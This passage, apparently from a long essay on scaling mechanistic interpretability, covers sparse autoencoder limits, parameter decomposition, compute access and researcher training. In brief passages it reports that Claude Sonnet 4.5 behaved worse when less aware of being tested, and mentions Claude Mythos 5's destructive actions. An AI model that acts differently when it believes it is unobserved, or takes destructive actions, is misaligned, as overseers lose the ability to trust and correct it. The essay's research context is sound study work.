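5. *Zooming out.* A researcher who had every feature and every connection would still have far too many to make sense of, and would need some way to see larger structures.

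Faster pipelines help much less with interference weights than with missing features, because researchers first need a rule for deciding which connections to ignore. Anthropic's team suggested in a 2025 follow-up that analysing a whole model mechanistically may depend mainly on whether researchers can ignore these connections.

Olah also reconsidered what a feature is. Anthropic had earlier called a representation linear if each feature had its own direction, but Olah now thought this definition treated two separate claims as one. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, like an arrow that only gets longer or shorter. The second is that features add together when several are present, and that a longer arrow means more of whatever the feature represents.

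The way a model represents days of the week could contradict the first claim but not the second. If it represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days may form a continuous ring, which an SAE would have to split into separate features. Olah thought most research could adapt to that with little change, but that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add together.

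### Features too rare to find

By Olah's count, Anthropic's largest SAE had found 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, most of them much rarer. Olah called the missing features a kind of dark matter, after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly but can detect by its influence.

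This is partly an argument for hiring engineers. Suppose a particular coffee shop comes up once in every 10 billion tokens. A harvest of 3 billion tokens, the size of Goodfire's, has about a three in four chance of missing it. A team would need a trillion tokens to see the shop about 100 times. Goodfire's ten nodes would take 83 days to harvest that many, but 100 nodes could do it in just over eight days.

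The SAE also has to grow. A hundred times 13 million features is 1.3 billion. With activations of the width assumed earlier for Kimi K2, an SAE of that size would have nearly 19 trillion weights, about 19 times as many as Kimi K2. Good engineers might train it with several times less compute, but that would still be far too much to spend on finding features for coffee shops. Olah thought the outcome depended on whether someone could invent a version of the method that was orders of magnitude more efficient, which seemed possible but very uncertain. Otherwise, researchers would have to study the rarest features indirectly, without extracting them.

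Olah pointed out that rare features matter less because models seldom use them. That holds for a feature representing coffee shops, but a safety team may care most about something a model does once in a billion tokens.

### Doubts about the features that SAEs do find

A dashboard can show whether the text that activates the bridge feature is about the bridge, but it is harder to find out how often the feature stays inactive on text that is about the bridge. In the same July notes, three members of Anthropic's team described trying to measure this. For each of four concepts, they had Claude rate 160,000 short passages for relevance. The bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features didn't quite match the concepts the team had named them after, and there was some evidence that several features together covered each broad topic.

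*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey led by Lee Sharkey, calls for both conceptual and practical improvements to the field's methods and says that current ways of decomposing a network "lack solid theoretical foundations". Sharkey, who now works at Goodfire, listed the main anomalies in a 2025 essay, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. Small SAEs miss features, but large ones tend to split them, so one bridge feature might become separate features for suspension bridges and railway bridges. A narrow feature can also absorb cases from a broad one. For example, the general bridge feature might stop responding to the Golden Gate Bridge because that bridge has its own feature.

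Sharkey thinks many of these problems come from the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. The essay describes SAE research as having entered a crisis, with Google DeepMind's negative results as the final trigger, but it also says existing methods can still yield real progress.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, gives a mathematical reason for doubt in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated set of comic song lyrics about the field. Even if an SAE rebuilt every activation perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity, a different set of features could do the same. If an SAE represents the bridge with one feature at strength 1, two features with the same direction, each at strength 0.5, would rebuild the activation equally well and have the same penalty. The loss is the same either way, so a researcher tends to choose whichever answer looks more interpretable.

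This makes large runs risky as well as expensive. If a concept is missing, the team has to retrain with different settings to tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE failed to find it. Potts estimates that the computing for training the Gemma Scope SAEs alone would cost $210,000–350,000.

Another objection is that SAEs may describe the wrong thing. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such methods are likely to find patterns that help to summarise the activations, instead of the features that the model uses in its computations. One of its writers acknowledged in a comment that the argument wasn't conclusive.

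Some evidence counts against it. In Anthropic's April 2024 notes, Jack Lindsey reported switching off or doubling features in a four-layer model and measuring how much worse its predictions became. Compared with other changes of similar size, these hurt predictions more than expected by chance. The results were preliminary, however, and a blend of two real features could probably pass the same test. Steering with the bridge feature is similarly inconclusive, since turning it up to ten times its natural maximum doesn't show how the model normally uses it.

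### Two criticisms of the whole programme

In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Stephen Casper made ten predictions about what it would achieve. Casper judged that the paper did three of the ten things, slightly fewer than the expected 3.74, and gave it a score of −0.74. Casper's stronger complaint was about what the paper left out, such as evidence that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could. Casper began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety did.

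A commenter replied that it was important to learn how well the method scaled, and that eye-catching results helped build interest in the field. Casper didn't think SAE research was misguided. He mainly wanted Anthropic to compare SAEs with simpler methods on useful tasks. His argument is a good reason to doubt that size alone is progress. But a team that took his advice might end up working like Google DeepMind's and do no more theory than before.

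Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and suggest that the right units may not exist. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a kilobyte, about a paragraph. A summary that short must leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

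They also list methods that disappointed. Researchers who looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an older language model, found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they used a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

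The comparison of terabytes with a paragraph shows only that nobody will explain a whole model in a paragraph. An auditor often wants to explain one action, and most of the weights may have little to do with it. The record of failures is a stronger argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that companies should put fewer resources into mechanistic work and study patterns across many neurons at once, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to develop it, and it relies on the same kind of steering that the large teams already use. Their argument supports the concepts-first view's doubts about scaling, but they don't expect better concepts to make the mechanistic approach work.

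### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers have responded to these doubts by changing the unit they study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. When they cut the model down to the part needed for one simple task, the remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts. Gao has since written *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. But training sparse models this way means building a special model, and a safety team usually has to study one that already exists.

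Parameter decomposition works on existing models. It splits up a model's weights, which perform the computation, rather than its activations, which are the results. The idea is that only some parts of the weights should matter for any given input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the model's output on a sentence about bridges.

The first version of the method used too much memory, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains, because every piece was as large as the whole model. For a model with 28 million weights to decompose, 10,000 pieces would require 280 billion numbers. The newer method splits each weight matrix $W$ into much simpler pieces:

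$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_{c} \mathbf{u}_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x}) + \Delta\mathbf{x}$$

Each piece measures how far the activation $\mathbf{x}$ points along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$. The pieces and the leftover matrix $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, improved this method and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

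1. The program divides the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces.
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The program turns the pieces down and checks whether the model's output stays the same. It can't turn a piece below its importance score, so it must leave a piece that scores 1 alone, but can set one that scores 0 to any strength.
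4. It chooses some of these settings at random. It chooses others with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that looks for the settings that damage the output most.
5. Training adjusts the pieces and the scores to keep the output accurate while making as few pieces as possible important at any token. It also penalises pieces that are important too often.

The adversary matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so someone using a simple test would conclude that both are unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

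After training, only about 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the original to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation, kept producing more features as they got bigger. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, at least on this model. It also found single operations that spanned several attention heads, such as attending to the previous token, which is progress on Olah's third hurdle.

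The most important result for the hiring argument comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of pieces that could produce this answer, without using the adversary. They found six, in two pathways. One pathway carried the information that a princess is female, and the other carried the information that a pronoun was likely to follow the verb. Using only these six pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895.

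That explanation outperforms the model, but it is incomplete. When the adversary turned some of the supposedly unimportant pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research that isolates parts of a network. If so, a team that scaled up the simpler test could produce thousands of diagrams, most of them wrong.

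VPD still has serious faults. When the program kept only the important pieces, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. An adversary given more search steps could also wreck the output. VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

The researchers also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they had picked an easy case. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is, so their new unit has a conceptual problem too.

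### Why a team might scale up anyway

Tom Henighan, then on Anthropic's team, wrote in its April 2024 notes that a wrong theory can still be useful. Scientists once thought heat was a weightless substance called caloric, which repelled itself and so spread from hot objects to cold ones. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to work out the Carnot cycle, which is still the basis of heat engine theory. The caloric theory also led to a correction to Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Henighan thought superposition might also turn out to be wrong, but that research based on it could still produce lasting results.

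The example of Carnot is a good one, but it doesn't support every use of a wrong theory. He falsely assumed that an engine passes on all the caloric it takes in, yet his conclusion about the limits of engines survived. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested should also survive, because it doesn't depend on what a feature is. An estimate of how many features a model has does depend on that, so it might not survive. Henighan also said that designing experiments to prove current theories wrong would be a central challenge, and a team that hires only to scale up its methods may have nobody to design them.

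Potts also thinks that benchmarks help new concepts get attention. Without them, he argues, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with an unusual idea has no quick way to show that it works. His group built AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs, in a few months and with little money. Potts still has some sympathy with the argument, made by some researchers at Anthropic, that a young field needs room to explore without benchmarks.

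Scale can also reveal conceptual problems. Nobody would have noticed missing coffee shops in a one-layer model that had never learned about them. Many of the pieces VPD found seem to deal with closing brackets, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this may be because closing brackets is one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. To find out whether parameter decomposition can explain planning or deception, researchers have to try it on a model capable of them.

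Olah's hurdles don't have to come first either. He thought they didn't block other research the way superposition had, so people could work on several hurdles at once and study what models do in the meantime. VPD will need engineers too. Kimi K2 is about 15,000 times larger than the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and they expect scaling up to require more efficient code as well as a better adversary.

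## Who can contribute as projects grow

Taking apart a model the size of Kimi K2 is a big project, whichever method a team chooses. Supporters of the specialist view expect such projects to let more people into the field, because they create jobs for engineers and produce tools that others can use. A supporter of the combined-role view would worry that newcomers without access to the system can't learn to do both halves of the work. Someone who thinks concepts should come first may care more about who picks the questions, since tools built for today's methods may be useless for testing a new idea.

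### Software engineers without research experience

An experienced engineer mainly needs a job offer, because the job provides model weights, chips and colleagues. Anthropic's engineering roles no longer require research experience, but there is no public count of how many people it has hired without it. Emmanuel Ameisen told Latent Space that people at Anthropic can move between teams fairly easily if they can test ideas quickly. Ameisen had done so, but was already an employee.

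In *Scaling a Model in a Month*, Yang describes joining Reticular AI, a biology start-up, in early 2025 as an undergraduate with some training in systems and machine learning. Yang's job was to train SAEs on a protein model with 3 billion parameters. The activations took up about 10 TB, and one SAE could take a week to train, partly because Yang's code handled activations one at a time when the team had already grouped them into batches of 2,048. After Yang fixed this and rebuilt how data reached the GPUs, a run took 12 hours on eight of them. The team could then try more designs, and found that 8 to 32 active features were enough to recover the model's performance at predicting protein structure. Yang became second author of the team's paper.

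This is one person's account of a success, and the start-up had plenty of computing credits. Still, the founders had considered paying another company more than $150,000 for the training, so they clearly valued the engineering.

Engineers can also contribute without joining a research team. Johnny Lin, who used to work at Apple, created Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the insides of models, in 2023. It began as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the game collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. Lin credits Joseph Bloom, who has trained several of the SAEs on the site, with the decision in early 2024 to drop the game and build general tools for researchers. Lin needed a researcher's advice on what to build, and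 grants to pay for it.

### Academics and students

Academics usually have colleagues and research questions, but many lack the hardware and engineering help to study a large model. Elana Simon at Stanford, whose protein study Reticular extended, had examined only the smallest model in the family, with 8 million parameters. According to Yang, Simon had access only to gaming GPUs with little memory and couldn't count on getting the same one from day to day.

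In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common this problem is by recording how well the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Much better open models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering was part of the obstacle. They didn't ask the researchers why they chose their models, though, and some had probably picked a small model because it was easier to understand.

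Hardware requirements may limit who can work on the largest models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each, so a team would need eleven GPUs with 80 GB of memory just to load it. Hao, Huang and colleagues found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) that papers on large pretrained models at eight leading conferences used a median of four GPUs. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and the true median may be higher. For 65 of the 140 papers they could check against a survey, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper mentioned.

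The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run from Northeastern University, is meant to close this gap. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million award, as NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch style, using a free library called NNsight.
2. The library turns the code into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations and the points in the model where each one attaches, and sends it to NDIF.
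3. NDIF already has the model loaded. It inserts the operations as the model runs and sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code activate three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can change one setting to run the experiment on their own computer or on NDIF's. Several researchers can share one copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for a whole copy alone. NDIF's engineers thus do much of the work for universities that Anthropic's engineers do for their colleagues with Garcon.

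NDIF lists 32 papers that used it. Its home page also gives figures of more than 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 citations, but the 32 papers are better evidence of use, since people often cite tools they haven't used.

Academics in the United States can also apply for computing time from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, in subjects from crop pests to cancer treatment. NSF also says that the company Voltage Park agreed to give the programme a million hours on H100 GPUs.

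Small interpretability projects need very little compute. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies how the training method affects how easy it is to interpret test models that researchers have deliberately given an unusual behaviour. The project took about 192 hours on H100s and 62 on older A100s. At assumed rental prices of $3 and $2 an hour, that would cost about $700, plus fees for the commercial models it used. Voltage Park's donation would cover the H100 time for about 5,200 projects of this size.

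Having fewer GPUs also seems to reduce researchers' influence less than one might expect. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total GPU power but only 27–32% of the citations. After controlling for topic, year and venue, they found that ten times the GPU power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile.

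These papers cover much more than interpretability, and Chen and colleagues measured the hardware that papers reported, not how long anyone used it. We may also learn nothing about a large model from a well-cited paper on a small one. Chen and colleagues think the divide is moving from who owns GPUs towards who can access models and afford to use them. That description fits interpretability researchers' position well.

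### Independent researchers

A person working alone may have no cluster, no colleagues and no salary, but can still train an SAE. Suppose someone picks one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. For 100 million tokens at 2 bytes a number, the activations take up

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 461 \text{ GB}$$

which fits on one disk. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 75 million weights and needs 1.2 GB of memory for them during training, so a gaming GPU can hold it. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 4 billion tokens. Our researcher has a fortieth of that, but Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that going through the same activations 40 times would do nearly as well. This takes about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, or five hours on a GPU that manages 100 trillion a second. The disk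 has to supply about 1 GB a second to keep up, so it should be a solid-state drive.

Storage and memory needs rise quickly as projects grow. Activations from all 26 layers would fill 12 TB. An SAE with a million features on a single layer would need 77 GB for its weights during training, nearly all the memory of an H100.

A person with one disk can probably do without the elaborate shuffling that Anthropic built. In a joint report by five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take over 130 TB. They recommend that most researchers use a refillable buffer instead, as Llama Scope did. They also trained transcoders without any shuffling and found that training was less stable but the final result changed little.

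Mistakes are harder to avoid. In *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)*, Pesjak tried to repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet study on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using an SAE with 65,536 features. The attempt partly worked, with one feature responding to medical writing in both English and Spanish. Amplifying a medical feature also made the model's answers sound clinical.

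But other features never activated, and some responded to commas and line breaks. A bug made the validation code load whole files of about 81,000 activations, so batch size seemed to make no difference. The automatic labels for features were often nonsense until Pesjak switched from the base model to its instruction-tuned version. After moving to a computing cluster, Pesjak lost a 48-hour job when it ran out of memory without warning, and then built dashboards to monitor the hardware. Pesjak concluded that beyond a certain point interpretability "stops being a modeling problem and becomes a systems problem".

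An infrastructure engineer would probably have set up the monitoring on the first day, and someone who had trained SAEs before would have expected the punctuation features. Pesjak had to learn both jobs by making mistakes. The account gives examples but no measurements, so it shows that one person can get an SAE working on a small model, but not how good the SAE was.

Public releases let people skip most of these steps. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million features, and making it took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that building the successor to that release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion SAE and transcoder parameters. No individual could pay for that, but anyone can download the results for free.

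People can use Neuronpedia to search more than 50 million features, steer models and draw attribution graphs without downloading anything or having their own GPU. By August 2025 users had generated over 7,000 graphs there, according to Lindsey and colleagues, many of them probably just to try it out. Neuronpedia also hosts *natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic trained to translate activations into English. Every user gets 120 requests an hour, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

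For people with access to bigger machines, Lin released the software that runs the site (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as the standard Transformers library. It includes a calculator that recommends which GPU to rent for a given model and experiment.

Even with all this help, few independent researchers seem to lead papers at the top conferences. In Hao and colleagues' sample of about 6,500 papers on large pretrained models, only 239 had a senior author from outside universities and companies, and that group includes authors at hospitals. But the sample ends in 2024 and leaves out blogs and forums, where independent interpretability researchers often publish.

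### Theorists who write little production code

To test an idea, a theorist usually needs a tool that somebody else has built or a colleague willing to run the experiment. Ameisen told Latent Space that hardly anyone has an assistant who will work on an idea for three months and report back. Theorists also have trouble getting hired, since Anthropic and OpenAI both expect their interpretability researchers to write code.

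Public tools help a theorist most when they produce a result that nobody can explain. Lin and Chanin fed SAE features into a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic had designed for activations, and it sometimes described the features correctly. They say they have "no idea why" and ask readers for a theory. They also want proper experiments to go with it, so a theorist would still do better with some coding skill or a partner who can code.

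Lindsey and colleagues describe two different accounts of how language models add numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that the models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. A theorist could work on a better training objective using a small model and very little computing power.

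Toy experiments have become easier too. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) points to a tutorial for training tiny SAEs on artificial data, where the researcher chooses the true features and can check whether the SAE finds them.

It is hard to tell how many theorists get stuck anyway, because failed job applications and experiments that nobody agreed to run leave no public record, while successful collaborations produce papers.

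### Choices that come with the tools

People who use a released SAE accept its makers' decisions about which layers to cover, how many features to look for and what text to train on. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. They made transcoders, which attribution graphs normally rely on, only for the smallest model.

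These gaps affected later research. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relied on SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but reports that no public transcoders existed for three other models, including the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It concludes that units a model already has are almost as easy to interpret as SAE features. Researchers can therefore use SAEs that others trained to question whether SAEs are needed.

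Google DeepMind filled many of these gaps in Gemma Scope 2 by adding transcoders for every layer of every model. It made cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers at once, for only the two smallest model sizes. Lindsey and colleagues found that these generally work better than single-layer transcoders, though not dramatically. Anyone who wants them for the 27-billion-parameter model has to train them, and the memory required grows with the square of the number of layers.

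The makers may also lose interest, as Google DeepMind partly has in SAEs. Outsiders can then fill in for a company on a smaller scale. By October 2026, Neuronpedia had SAEs for the newer Gemma 4 and credited them to David Chanin, who develops an open library for training SAEs. Lin and Chanin had announced eight SAEs in May 2026, most of them from individual researchers, and each covered a single layer near the middle of a model.

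Users can choose which behaviour to study, which prompts to try and what to conclude. They have much less say over the units of analysis, which matters most to people who doubt that SAE features are the right units. NDIF suits these researchers better because it gives them the model's raw activations and lets them choose their method.

### What stays closed

Outsiders can't use any of these tools on the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because the companies keep the weights secret. Even the groups that companies invite to test a model before release usually see only what it writes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such *black-box access* as typical of third-party evaluations. These groups also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and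 the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies have understandable reasons for limiting access to their models. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, and even limited access can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture using only the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Arranging safe access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could deal with most of these risks, for example by letting evaluators run approved kinds of analysis through an interface without giving them the weights.

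NNsight already works roughly this way, and a company could in principle run a similar server for its own models. But a user who could save any activation would learn a lot about the model's design, so the company would have to limit what left the server, and each limit would rule out some experiments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match full access to a model's internals with the most demanding standard the code mentions, so evaluators probably can't count on getting it soon.

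OpenAI's plan for embedded assessments is a real step towards openness, but it mainly helps people who already work for the four groups involved. A student with a good idea about OpenAI's models still has to persuade one of those groups to try it.

Open models make up for part of this. Goodfire could study Kimi K2 Thinking because Moonshot publishes the weights, NDIF offers Llama 3.1 405B, and Neuronpedia hosts DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For general questions about how language models work, an open model may do as well as a closed one. Lindsey and colleagues say that outside groups using small open models have reproduced many of the findings from Anthropic's attribution graphs. When Gemma 2 2B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, features for Texas become active before the ones for saying "Austin", although the graph also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But Lindsey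 and colleagues add that findings in small models are often less "exciting" than what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers cannot find out why a particular closed model did something by studying an open model instead. Anthropic could investigate Claude Mythos 5's destructive actions because it had the model's activations, but researchers outside the company had to rely on its account of what it found.

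## How people are trained now that AI agents write much of the code

Newcomers to interpretability usually start on open models, since outsiders can't practise on the internals of Claude or Gemini. They can pick up the standard methods in a few weeks. They need much longer to learn to work in a company's codebase or to tell which questions are worth asking, and few courses teach either. AI agents now also write much of the code that beginners used to write themselves and learn from.

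### Learning alone

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends that people teach themselves in three stages:

1. Spend a month at most on the basics. The learner writes a small transformer from scratch and learns to code a few standard techniques, such as training a probe, using an existing SAE, and copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes.
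2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. The learner runs many quick experiments, then takes at least an hour after each project to work out what went wrong.
3. Work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint the learner drops the project unless it looks really promising. The ones that survive can grow into papers.

The order in which people learn research skills depends on how quickly they get feedback on each one. A bug usually shows up within minutes, but it can take months to find out that a question wasn't worth asking. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry at first about *research taste*, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones. He also warns them not to spend months reading papers before writing any code.

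For the first stage, Nanda recommends ARENA, a free course of coding exercises in which learners build a transformer like GPT-2. An AI model can now do many of these exercises for them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in an interview that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. But he said people who are learning to code should use them only as tutors, "because otherwise you won't understand it". If nobody will ever build on a piece of code, Nanda is happy for an agent to write all of it.

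*On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a learner's personal account, describes an experiment with the opposite approach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the vast majority of the code for a project on whether a circuit found on one prompt also works on similar prompts. The learner wants to understand the code as well as if they had written every line. This may be possible, but people easily overestimate how well they understand code they have only read. A good check is to change a line and predict what will happen before running it.

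### Mentors and fellowships

MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher. Its co-director Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that it began with a pilot group of five. Nanda supervises people through MATS, and says that newcomers to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. The programme also teaches some of the conceptual work that few employers advertise for. On its *Lee Sharkey* page, MATS offers a place in London with Sharkey, whose team at Goodfire develops parameter decomposition.

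MATS relies heavily on choosing the right people. In the programme's 2024 study of what employers need, yams, Jones and colleagues explain that the research phase lasts only ten weeks, while the skills usually take years to learn. They find it more reliable to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. A participant's later success is therefore weak evidence of how much the programme taught them.

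The same caution applies to Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past cohorts joined the company full time. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Fellows have produced substantial work, including the public version of the attribution graph tools.

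Anthropic's fellows don't necessarily learn to use the company's own systems. The University of Chicago's listing for the fellowship says that they mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open models and public interfaces. They get a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States and about $15,000 a month for computing. This setup is plenty for many interpretability projects, but it gives fellows little practice with a production codebase.

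Goodfire's fellowships are closer to an engineering job. In autumn 2025, Goodfire (2025) invited researchers and engineers to spend three months in its San Francisco office, each working with a senior researcher. Each fellow had to produce something tangible, which could be a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. The company was particularly keen on engineers who wanted to move into interpretability.

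Goodfire's *Research Engineering Fellow* posting, however, required at least five years' experience in machine-learning infrastructure, product or backend engineering. Previous interpretability work was helpful but not required. Fellows would turn a prototype into a reliable service and write instructions for running it. The programme taught interpretability to people who could already build production systems. Anthropic's fellowship, by contrast, is open to people who have never done machine learning.

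### What engineers and academics each have to learn

Sam Zimmerman's advice for applicants, *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, appeared in Anthropic's research notes in April 2025. Zimmerman thought engineers often need to study the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the particular difficulties of basic science. Academics often haven't worked with large, complicated codebases or in fast-moving teams, so Zimmerman advised them to write clean code that runs reasonably fast, learn the full range of what Python can do, and get comfortable sharing a codebase.

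Academics could practise by fixing bugs, adding features or writing tests for established open-source projects, where experienced developers would review their work. Many projects label easy problems "good first issue". Coding agents can now solve a lot of these, so a learner can submit an acceptable fix without understanding the project. The exercise is still useful if the learner finds the fault before asking an agent for a second opinion.

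Zimmerman also wanted people who were excited that many of the field's most important questions have no clear answers. A year later Anthropic no longer required research experience from its engineers, which suggests it was willing to teach them the science on the job. Production engineering is harder to learn outside a job, because a student can't easily recreate a codebase that hundreds of people change every day.

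### What employers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

MATS has interviewed employers twice about the people they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman held 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Both studies cover AI safety as a whole, so they describe interpretability only indirectly.

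In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues sorted people into three types. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and create new research agendas. *Amplifiers* understand the research well enough to take part, but are most useful managing people and projects. Few people fit only one type. For example, they count Chris Olah as an Iterator, although his five hurdles are mostly conceptual problems.

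In 2024, safety teams at the largest companies most wanted Iterators because the teams had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, since their founders could no longer manage everyone. Few employers wanted Connectors who didn't already have a record of good ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" without very good ideas. But many MATS applicants hoped to become Connectors.

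None of the three types is an infrastructure specialist. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said research engineers were more important than the study implied, and that the Claude 3 Sonnet paper would have been impossible without them. The same person said the team's most important vacancy was for a manager. One of the study's contributors replied that a research engineer was much like an Iterator, though with different technical requirements. That description fits the combined-role view well, but it doesn't cover someone who manages storage and never runs an experiment.

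In late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years as AI took over day-to-day experiments. Organisations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people whose main job is to carry out technical work.

MATS also asked what applicants lacked. Employers wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, quickly understand infrastructure others had built, and judge how long code needed to last. A script for one afternoon's experiment needs much less care than a pipeline that 20 people will use for a year. MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

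The shortage of senior researchers makes these gaps harder to close. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, which makes it harder for good candidates without connections to get hired. MATS found that the largest companies mostly use existing staff as the engineers who put safety methods into production. Outsiders can't learn that work beforehand because it depends on the company's own systems.

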